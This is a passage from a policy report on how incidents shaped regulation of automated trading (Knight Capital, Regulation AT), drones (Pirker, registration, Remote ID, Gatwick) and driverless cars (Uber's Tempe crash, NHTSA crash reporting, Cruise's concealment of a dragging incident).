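In October 2013, more than 14 months after the failure, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

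The case shows that a firm can break the rule without intending to. The main charge was for missing controls, and the SEC dated the violation from July 2011, when the rule took effect for Knight, over a year before the bad trades. It noted that comparing the orders entering the program with those leaving it, or having a second person check the update, could have helped. The SEC called the violations wilful, but in securities law this means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

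The chief executive's annual certificate was also defective, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply rather than that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error but still counted it as a violation by the firm. It did not penalise any individual in the case.

The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's loss, so it can't have added much to the firm's own reasons for caution. It probably mattered more as a warning to other brokers, whose mistakes might mainly hurt people outside the firm. In 2016 the SEC fined the broker Merrill Lynch $12.5 million under the same rule for failing to block orders that caused several brief price collapses.

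### Regulation SCI and the failure of Regulation AT

Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) covers the institutions that run the market, such as stock exchanges, clearing houses and the larger private trading venues. It requires them to keep their systems reliable, test their backup plans and promptly report serious failures to the SEC. It replaced a voluntary programme from 1989. Two days after Knight's failure, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said she had asked staff to speed up work on such a rule. But the final version did not cover ordinary brokers, so it would not have applied to the system that failed at Knight.

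The CFTC tried to go further in futures markets. Its proposed Regulation AT (Automated Trading) would have required many algorithmic traders to register, test their programs and use controls to stop bad orders. They would also have had to keep their source code and let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena.

Trading firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that a leak could ruin them. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which it would need a subpoena or a special vote of its commissioners to get the code. The opposition continued, and the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020. That December it adopted three broad principles, which require futures exchanges to make rules against disruptions from electronic trading, run their own checks on orders, and report significant disruptions to the CFTC.

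The firms had reasonable objections to source code inspection. Inspectors reading Knight's new code might have found nothing wrong with it, because the immediate fault was that one server did not have it. Testing and controls on orders would have been more useful, but the CFTC had tied them to its most unpopular demand. By 2020 a decade had passed since the flash crash, and the delay also helped the opponents, much as Birkland's account would predict.

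### The rules in 2026

The rules that regulators adopted between 2010 and 2014 have largely lasted. The market access rule still applies to brokers. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing the single-stock circuit breakers with price bands that block trades too far from recent prices and pause trading if the price does not return. The bands have not prevented all disorder. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, while some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for the market-wide circuit breakers, which halted trading four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread.

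European rules are stricter in some respects. Since January 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to notify their regulator, test their systems and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. In the United States, the SEC proposed in 2023 to extend Regulation SCI to the largest brokers but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

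## Drones: from hobby to registered aircraft, 2011 to 2026

When a drone crashed or flew close to an airliner, aviation regulators often had no idea who had been flying it, whereas every order in automated trading carries a broker's identifier, so regulators know whom to question after an accident. The United States therefore made drone owners register from December 2015, and later made most drones broadcast an identification number and their position. Over the same years, it also allowed much more flying, especially by businesses.

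### A hobby with voluntary rules

People flew model aircraft for generations with almost no government supervision. The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), the main American hobbyists' association, was founded in 1936, before the FAA, the US aviation regulator. In 1981 the FAA advised hobbyists to stay below 400 feet and away from airports, but compliance was voluntary. *Drone Sightings and Close Encounters* (Gettinger and Holland Michel, 2015) describes incidents under this arrangement as "exceedingly rare".

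The arrangement worked because most people who flew models belonged to a community that taught them its rules. But by 2015 anyone could buy a camera drone for a few hundred dollars and fly it the same day without having heard of the AMA.

Congress had meanwhile strengthened the hobbyists' position. Section 336 of a 2012 aviation law barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" if it met five conditions. These included flying purely for fun, following a national hobby organisation's safety guidelines and giving way to aircraft with people on board. The FAA could still take action against anyone who endangered other aircraft. Businesses had no such exemption, and the FAA had told them in 2007 that its mandatory rules applied to them.

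### Pirker and the meaning of "aircraft"

On 17 October 2011, Raphael Pirker flew a small remote-controlled plane around the University of Virginia to take aerial pictures for a paying client. The FAA alleged that he flew it through a tunnel with cars in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person who had to dodge. In June 2013 it ordered him to pay $10,000 for operating an aircraft in a careless or reckless manner.

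Pirker replied that his plane was a model and that the rule covered only aircraft. In March 2014, Judge Patrick Geraghty agreed. He reasoned that the FAA had long treated models as a separate class, and that under its new reading someone could break aviation law by flying a paper plane.

In November 2014, the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, reversed the judge's decision in *Huerta v. Pirker*. The Board relied on a definition Congress wrote in 1958, under which an aircraft is "any contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in, the air". It acknowledged that the definition was broad but found no exception for small or unmanned devices. The Board sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had been careless, but he settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting any violation.

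Geraghty's paper plane example is a good objection to the definition but a weak one to the penalty, because the rule applies only to flying that endangers people or property. The Board's reading meant drone pilots already had a duty of care, backed by fines, before any famous accident. Officials had stretched an existing law to cover a new machine, as they had in the Morris case.

### The White House lawn and the reported sightings

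The White House crash came days after Pirker settled. It set off a security lockdown, and the drone's pilot worked for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the government, according to The Washington Times (2015). The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia said a forensic analysis supported the pilot's account, because the drone had not been responding to its controller when it came down.

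The software update from the manufacturer, DJI, came within two days and also created no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports, but most owners could decline to install it (Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (2015)).

Pilots were also reporting many more drones. The FAA received 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights in 2014 and 1,133 in the first eleven months of 2015. An FAA spokesperson said reports rose because more people were flying drones and because pilots and air traffic controllers had become more aware of them.

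It was unclear how many of these reports described real danger. In August 2015 the FAA published 764 of them under a headline about "close calls". The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) counted only 27 close calls or near misses among them, or 3.5% (AVweb's *Drone-Airplane Conflicts Are Rare*). Some of the reports did not involve drones, according to the academy's *AMA Responds to the FAA's Drone Sighting Report* (2015). Gettinger and Holland Michel, however, classed 35.5% of the 921 incidents they examined as close encounters.

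The two counts differ mainly because they use different definitions. The AMA counted a report only if it mentioned a near collision or an evasive manoeuvre. Gettinger and Holland Michel also counted any drone within 500 feet of an aircraft and any report whose description suggested danger. The AMA had an interest in a low number, and its test would miss a drone that passed before the pilot could react. But the 500-foot test also has a weakness, because distances judged from a fast-moving cockpit are unreliable. As late as May 2017, the FAA had not confirmed any collision between a civilian drone and a civilian aircraft, according to General Aviation News' *As drone sales soar majority of reports remain simple sightings* (2017).

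### Registration in nine weeks

On 19 October 2015 Anthony Foxx, the transportation secretary, announced that drone owners would have to register. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx Announces Unmanned Aircraft Registration Requirement* (2015) set a deadline of 20 November for a task force to work out the details. The rule took effect on 21 December, nine weeks after the announcement and almost 11 months after the White House crash.

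The registration rule covered drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds (250 grams to 25 kilograms). Hobbyists paid $5, gave their name, postal address and email address, and marked a registration number on each drone. People who already owned drones had until 19 February 2016 to register. Anyone who failed to register risked fines or up to three years in prison.

American agencies normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments before they adopt a rule, which often takes years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) skipped that stage for drone registration. In *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015), it argued that waiting would endanger the public, because people were about to start flying some 800,000 new drones in the last three months of the year. Many would be Christmas presents for people who knew nothing about airspace. Foxx also cited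 holiday sales to explain the hurry (Cooley's *DOT/FAA Announce Study of UAS Registration Requirements with Adoption Likely to Follow*).

The White House crash was a triggering incident for this rule, since the FAA listed it among seven examples of what could go wrong. In other examples, a drone crashed into the stands during a US Open tennis match, debris cut an 11-month-old girl in Pasadena, and drones disrupted firefighting flights at two Californian wildfires. But registration would have added little at the White House, because the pilot came forward on his own. He had also borrowed the drone, so the registration number would have led investigators to his friend.

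The crash and the sightings made drone owners' anonymity look like a problem, and the sales forecast determined the deadline for addressing it. Registration was already a familiar remedy. Federal law had long required it for aircraft, and the airline pilots' union and members of Congress had been asking the government to extend the requirement to drones (Lowy, 2015, *Close calls with drones spur federal registration of owners*).

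Lowy also reported that the AMA accepted registration in principle but did not want it to become a "prohibitive burden" on people who had flown safely for decades. Daniel Castro, of a technology policy institute in Washington, warned that rushed rules could harm privacy, free speech and a young industry.

The FAA responded that the online system would cost the government and owners $56 million through 2020, compared with $383 million if commercial users had to keep using the old paper forms. This comparison favored the rule because all of the saving came from commercial users. Hobbyists had never had to register, so the rule added a small cost for them.

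### Struck down and restored

John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, sued, arguing that section 336 prohibited this kind of rule. A federal appeals court agreed in May 2017. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," Kavanaugh (2017) wrote in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*. By then about 760,000 hobbyists had registered, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won’t Fly*.

The FAA had argued that the law already required every aircraft owner to register, and that it had only stopped exempting models. The court answered that the rule created a new process, new fees and new penalties for people who had never had to deal with the FAA. This ruling is compatible with the Pirker decision, because a model plane could be an aircraft, and its pilot could be fined for endangering people, even though Congress had forbidden the FAA to write new rules for hobbyists who met the conditions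 Congress had set.

The court had pointed out that Congress could change the law, and Congress restored registration through a defence bill in December 2017, less than seven months after the ruling. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 5 October 2018 went further, repealing section 336 and requiring hobbyists to pass a knowledge test (McNabb 2018, *When Do Things Change for Recreational Operators?*). It also required them to stay below 400 feet in most places and get permission to fly near busy airports.

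Congress removed the hobby's protection from regulation six years after granting it, although no drone had yet killed anyone on an American airliner. The number of owners probably mattered more than any single accident. Section 336 relied on hobbyists learning the rules from an organisation such as the AMA, but most of the new owners had no connection with one.

### Permission for businesses

Before 2016, a company generally needed an individual exemption from the FAA to fly a drone. Part 107, a set of rules published in June 2016, allowed routine commercial flights with drones under 55 pounds. The pilot had to pass a test, fly in daylight or twilight, and keep the drone in sight.

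Taylor challenged these rules too, because they also covered hobbyists who did not meet all the conditions of section 336. He lost when *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Garland, 2018) held that the 2012 law protected only hobbyists who met all of them.

Part 107 put new duties on pilots. But unlike the rules that followed Gelsinger's death or the flash crash, its main effect was to permit commercial flights, most of which had been illegal. The drone industry wanted regulation for that reason.

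### Remote ID

A registration number painted on a drone does little to identify it in flight. In September 2017 a civilian drone hit a US Army helicopter near New York City. Investigators found part of the drone in the helicopter and traced the owner with the manufacturer's help. If the drone had missed, they would have had no part to trace.

Remote ID was designed to close this gap. It works like a number plate read by radio. In flight, the drone broadcasts an identification number, its position, altitude and speed, and its operator's position. Anyone nearby can pick up the signal with a suitable phone, but only the FAA and authorised officials can match the number to a name in the registry. Some proposals would similarly give AI agents identifiers that can be traced to their owners.

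Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, which sends the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position. They can also fly without Remote ID at FAA-approved sites. Drones of 250 grams or less flown only for fun are exempt.

| Date | Stage of the Remote ID rule |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The FAA publishes its proposal |
| 28 December 2020 | The FAA announces the final rule |
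| 16 September 2022 | Manufacturers must comply, although the FAA holds back from penalties for three more months |
| 16 September 2023 | Pilots must comply |
| 16 March 2024 | The FAA begins enforcement against pilots, after a delay because modules and approved sites were scarce |

The FAA announced Remote ID, which would make it easier for police and regulators to trace a dangerous flight. In return, a rule announced at the same time let trained commercial pilots fly at night, and in some cases over people, without individual waivers.

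The proposal drew tens of thousands of comments, many of them hostile. It would have required most drones to send their data over the internet to private companies, which might have charged a subscription. The FAA dropped that requirement and kept only the local broadcast. Hobbyists still objected to the price of broadcast modules, often $100 or more, which could be a large share of a home-built drone's value.

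Privacy was the harder dispute. Tyler Brennan, who owned a shop for drone racers, argued in court that the rule amounted to tracking people without a warrant. In July 2022 the appeals court that had ruled for Taylor rejected the claim. The court reasoned that people nearly always fly drones in public, and that the broadcast reveals a pilot's location only during the flight. It allowed for later challenges if officials misused the data.

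That answers the worry about the government better than the worry about strangers. Pilots feared that a thief or an angry neighbour could use the signal to find them, and keeping their names secret does not prevent that. The FAA replied that police need the pilot's position to stop a dangerous flight. The risk to pilots is reasonable if police use the signal, but in 2024 Congress's audit agency found that many police knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. Someone who plans to do harm can also disable the broadcast, so the rule works mainly against careless people.

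### Gatwick

The most disruptive drone incident of the period happened at Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport, although there may have been no drone. On the evening of 19 December 2018, a security officer reported seeing two drones. The airport closed its runway, and further reports kept it shut for most of the next 33 hours. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, disrupting Christmas travel for about 140,000 passengers.

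Police considered more than 100 of the sightings credible, but nobody produced a verified photograph. Officers arrested a local couple and released them without charge, and the force later paid them £200,000 in compensation and legal costs. During the search, a senior detective said there might never have been a drone. The force then attributed his comment to poor communication and insisted there had been one. The chief constable later conceded that some witnesses might have seen the police's own drones. Police closed the investigation in 2019 without finding a culprit.

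The government tightened the rules despite the doubts, perhaps because the closure itself had caused the harm. On 13 March 2019, 12 weeks after the first sighting, it extended the no-fly zone around airports from one kilometre to roughly five. From 30 November 2019, owners of drones weighing 250 grams or more had to register, and pilots had to pass an online test.

The ideas for both measures predated the Gatwick incident. The government had put registration and testing into law in May 2018 and consulted the public about airport zones that summer. The incident made a larger zone politically easier, much as the flash crash had helped a trading rule that was already drafted. But the two measures probably would not have stopped a deliberate intruder, who was already breaking the law by flying near the runway. Police did not get wider powers to make pilots land and to search for drones until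 2021.

### Tighter enforcement and longer flights, 2025 and 2026

Drones disrupted firefighting in California in 2015, and the FAA cited the incidents to argue for registration. In January 2025, a drone hit a firefighting plane near Los Angeles. The drone's pilot went to prison for an offence created by the same 2018 Act that had ended the hobby exemption.

Governments have also sought ways to stop drones in flight. In the United States this was legally difficult, partly because drones count as aircraft under the principle in Pirker's case, so shooting one down can be the federal crime of destroying an aircraft. Jamming a drone's radio link or intercepting its signals can break other laws. Until recently, Congress had exempted only a few federal departments from these laws.

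The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended these powers to trained state and local police and prison officers. Progress has been slow because the FBI certifies everyone at a single centre in Alabama. By July 2026, only 46 agencies had sent staff through the training, according to the US Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*). In October, 29 governors asked for more training (Walsh (2026), in *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). On 3 December, the Justice Department clarified which detection tools police can use without breaking surveillance laws, but the approved ways of stopping a drone remained limited (Wilkinson (2026), in *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*).

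Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) links a new federal programme to the use of cheap drones in recent wars. Hobbyists' accidents explain little of this recent tightening, and hobbyists may face stricter enforcement because of how armies have used similar drones.

Meanwhile, in August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, that would let businesses routinely fly drones beyond the operator's sight, as long-distance deliveries and pipeline inspections require. Businesses generally need individual permission for these flights now. Because much of the flying would be automated, the proposal would make the company, rather than an individual pilot, responsible for safety. The market access rule similarly put responsibility on brokers.

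A 2024 law gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final Part 108 rule. White House officials were still reviewing it four days before the deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

The main safety dispute is over who must give way. Hobbyists have always had to yield to aircraft with people on board. The proposal would sometimes give a drone operating under Part 108 priority over a crewed aircraft that was not broadcasting its position, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this provision in January 2026. If the FAA keeps it, pilots of small planes who have never had to carry a transmitter will have to buy one or keep out of the drones' way.

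## Driverless cars: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make companies responsible for automated drone flights. American authorities have taken longer to decide who is responsible for an automated car. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, prosecutors cleared the company and charged the employee behind the wheel. Three years later, federal regulators began requiring companies to report such crashes. In 2024 Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company, incurred penalties under this requirement for leaving the worst part of a collision out of its reports.

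### Arizona's invitation and the first Autopilot death

Regulators distinguish two kinds of automation. A driver assistance system can steer and control speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. In the United States, the federal government regulates the design of cars and the states regulate drivers, so a car that drives itself falls partly under federal rules and partly under state rules.

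California has required permits for testing automated cars since 2014. In December 2016 Uber started a service in San Francisco without a permit, and the state revoked the registrations of its 16 self-driving cars. Uber shipped its cars to Arizona, where the governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads". The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that the state required "no special permits or licensing". Ducey's 2015 executive order required only that somebody, inside the car or elsewhere, be able to direct its movement if necessary.

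Federal regulators were also lenient. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, hit a lorry trailer crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds, but neither the driver nor the car braked.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), Tesla's emergency braking was designed to prevent rear-end collisions, and no other manufacturer the agency asked had braking designed for crossing traffic either. Tesla had told drivers to pay full attention and to use automatic steering only on highways, although the software let them use it anywhere.

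In 2017 NHTSA had counted Tesla's instructions to drivers in the company's favour, but by 2024 it expected Tesla to design for drivers who ignored them. In an investigation that ran from June 2022 to April 2024, the agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a role. It concluded that the system's controls and warnings could be insufficient, and Tesla recalled every car equipped with Autopilot.

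### What the car detected in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate carmakers, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

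| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object that the system treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between a vehicle and an unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
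| 1.5 | It detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but it failed to predict where she was going. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road.

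Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car didn't warn the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its preset limits. Otherwise, it slowed the car gently and left any further action to the driver, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

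The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Uber did run both systems together when it resumed testing in December 2018. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

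The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over in an emergency. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of her time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her log unusual events, but its records showed no interaction then. Her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the collision.

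Uber had good reason to expect inattention. Vasquez had already completed the same route 73 times, and people who watch a machine that usually works tend to stop watching closely. Uber put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, then cut this to one, which let it run more cars. It rarely checked the videos of its drivers, yet in the year before the crash it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones. It fired nine and retrained the rest.

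### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber stopped road testing the next day, and eight days after the crash Ducey suspended its permission to test in Arizona. The company quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Polk (2019), a prosecutor in a neighbouring county, explained in a letter that the county attorney's office in Phoenix had passed her the charging decision because it had worked with Uber before. Almost a year after the crash, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further, according to Fortune (2019).

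Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal's online edition). She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

The safety driver's conviction is defensible, since she neglected her one main safety task. But she had not designed the braking, switched off Volvo's system or removed the second driver. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor management of safety, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing as contributing factors. Methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood may have impaired her judgement.

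Uber escaped punishment partly because so few rules applied to it. When Knight Capital's software failed, the SEC could penalise the firm for inadequate controls without proving that anyone had meant to do harm. Companies testing cars in Arizona had no similar duty to maintain adequate controls. Uber did not break any federal standard even by switching off the Volvo's emergency braking, because cars were not required to have it.

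Arizona still had not tightened its testing rules when the NTSB reported in November 2019, so another company could have tested there exactly as Uber had. But Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, published guidance in July 2018 that asked companies to use a second person in the car above 25 mph or give a single driver extra training. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. It was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied for its permits.

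### Compulsory crash reports

Federal policy at the time relied on companies to report voluntarily how they managed safety. By late 2019, only 16 had done so, although 62 had held permits to test in California that January. The NTSB recommended making these reports mandatory and having NHTSA assess them.

NHTSA (2020) refused in a letter to the NTSB, arguing that developers did not agree on how to judge such information and that the voluntary approach was "the best and quickest way" to advance safety and transparency. The first point was reasonable, because an official cannot easily approve a safety plan without a standard to measure it against, but it was no reason to avoid collecting facts about crashes.

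On 29 June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report those facts. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) covered automated driving systems and more advanced driver assistance, such as Autopilot. It applied to 108 companies, which risked fines of up to $22,992 a day for each violation (Jones Day's *Hands Off No More* (2021)). They had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or required a tow truck. They had to report less serious crashes monthly.

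NHTSA issued the order more than three years after Tempe, though it had the legal power to act sooner. An existing law lets it demand information from manufacturers, so it needed neither a new statute nor a long rulemaking. Krisher (2021) reported in *U.S. agency orders automated vehicle makers to report crashes* that the agency had been reluctant to regulate for fear of slowing down systems that might save lives. The Los Angeles Times' *‘A very big deal’* (2021) also describes enforcement under the first Trump administration as lax. The order came five months after President Biden took office.

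By then, NHTSA had sent special teams to 31 crashes involving driver assistance since June 2016, according to Krisher. Autopilot was involved in 25 of them, in which ten people had died. The NTSB had also pressed for broader oversight in a letter that February (Transport Topics' *Does Tesla Probe Signal a Get-Tough Era at NHTSA?*). Tempe probably helped put crash reporting on the agenda, but the growing number of Tesla crashes and the change of government explain the timing better. This fits O'Donovan's finding that policy windows tend to open after a series of similar events.

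The second Trump administration kept the order but relaxed it from 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. A crash involving only driver assistance no longer counts as serious just because a car needed towing. The monthly reports now cover only automated driving systems, and companies can generally leave out crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage, with exceptions such as crashes involving no other vehicle. The maximum fine rose with inflation to $27,874 a day.

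Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* but criticized the new version for doing little about companies that fail to report crashes. The amended order lasts three years, until April 2028. NHTSA has also announced plans to make crash reporting a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*.

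### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

In August 2023 California let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Cruise belonged mostly to General Motors, and Waymo belongs to Google's parent company. City officials had opposed the decision because stalled robotaxis were blocking fire engines. A week after the decision, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and the company agreed.

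On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

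A human driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise emphasised this to the press. It showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging. By the next morning its senior staff knew about the dragging, and they met several government agencies that day. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video in these meetings, but that connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive the officials.

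Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. The DMV received the full footage on 13 October and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company dismissed nine other senior people in December.

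| Consequence for Cruise | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of driverless permits | October 2023 | The crash and the concealment |
| Recall of 950 cars to correct the software | November 2023 | The crash |
| Settlement with the victim, reportedly worth at least $8 million | Reported in May 2024 | The crash |
| $112,500 penalty from the California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | The concealment |
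| $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA | September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports |
| $500,000 criminal fine | November 2024 | A false report to NHTSA |

All three financial penalties, totaling about $2.1 million, were for what Cruise told officials or left out. In the criminal case, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if it kept to the terms. Before 2021, Cruise would not have had to file such a report. The order that followed Tempe and the Autopilot crashes therefore did little to prevent the dragging, but it gave the government a way to punish Cruise for hiding it.

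The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, but it is hard to say what the DMV would have done if the company had been candid. The dragging revealed a dangerous fault, and the DMV could have acted on that fault alone. But after the collision with the fire engine, it had only asked Cruise to run fewer cars, so it might plausibly have required a smaller fleet or a short pause until the company fixed the software. Concealment made such leniency difficult because the DMV relied on Cruise for information about its cars.

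General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Cruise lost more than a year to the crash while Waymo kept growing, but a company with cheaper technology might have recovered.

### The rules in 2026

Until recently, California police had no clear way to ticket a car without a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a state law has let police send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice is not a fine, but the manufacturer must forward it to the DMV, which can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit. The same law lets emergency officials order a company to keep its cars out of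 an area. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially.

Juries can also impose much larger costs than regulators have. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a 2019 crash in Florida that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had been using Autopilot and was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury held the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, but $200 million of the award was punitive damages against the company. In Tempe, only the distracted driver was convicted. That was a criminal case, whereas a civil jury can divide the blame and needs less proof.

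NHTSA has continued to investigate individual companies. In October 2025 it began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's more advanced assistance system had driven through red lights and into oncoming lanes. That month it also began investigating Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software in December.

Federal policy has otherwise moved towards making driverless cars easier to sell. A company that wants to build a car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from safety standards written for human drivers. The administration opened a quicker exemption programme, previously limited to imports, to cars built in the United States (Mayer Brown, 2025). In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to rewrite some of the standards.

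Congress has tried to replace the differing state rules before. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but it stalled in the Senate, where some Democrats already had doubts about safety. Herzberg's death made those doubts harder to dismiss. In February 2026, a House subcommittee narrowly approved a new bill of the same name. It would raise the number of exempt cars each manufacturer can sell a year from 2,500 to 90,000 and limit states' power to set their own standards. In return, companies would have to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that their system is safe enough.

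### Crash rates and single incidents

Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. The company calculated that they had been in 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities. Crash rates therefore don't explain why regulators worry more about driverless cars than about human drivers.

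Safety statistics can mislead. When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in 2017, it reported that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed automatic steering. An outside research firm sued for the data and found that most of the cars lacked complete mileage records. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen. The Standing General Order does not solve this problem, because companies report crashes without the miles driven. NHTSA also warns that more than one company may report the same crash.

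Deaths are especially hard to compare because they are rare. About 1.26 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive roughly 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. Waymo's evidence is therefore much stronger for injuries than for deaths.

A single death can still be informative if it comes early. Uber's test cars had driven only about three million miles when one killed Herzberg. If they had been as safe as the average human driver, the chance of a death by then would have been around 4%, so stopping Uber after one crash was a sensible response to the data as well as to the publicity. Cruise is a better example of an incident counting for more than statistics, because it had published its own figures showing that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. But the DMV had just learned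 that it could not rely on what Cruise told it.

Single incidents have mostly determined when officials stopped a particular company, and have had less effect on the general rules. Arizona did not change its rules after the Tempe crash, and NHTSA tightened its own only after dozens of crashes. Publicity does not reliably produce a rule either. In October 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a popular cat that lived in a San Francisco corner shop. A city supervisor called for local voters to decide whether robotaxis could operate, but the state kept control of their permits.

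In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, and that the car had braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph before impact. The company contacted NHTSA the same day. The agency opened an investigation, and Waymo's cars stayed on the road.

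## Large incidents that left the rules mostly unchanged

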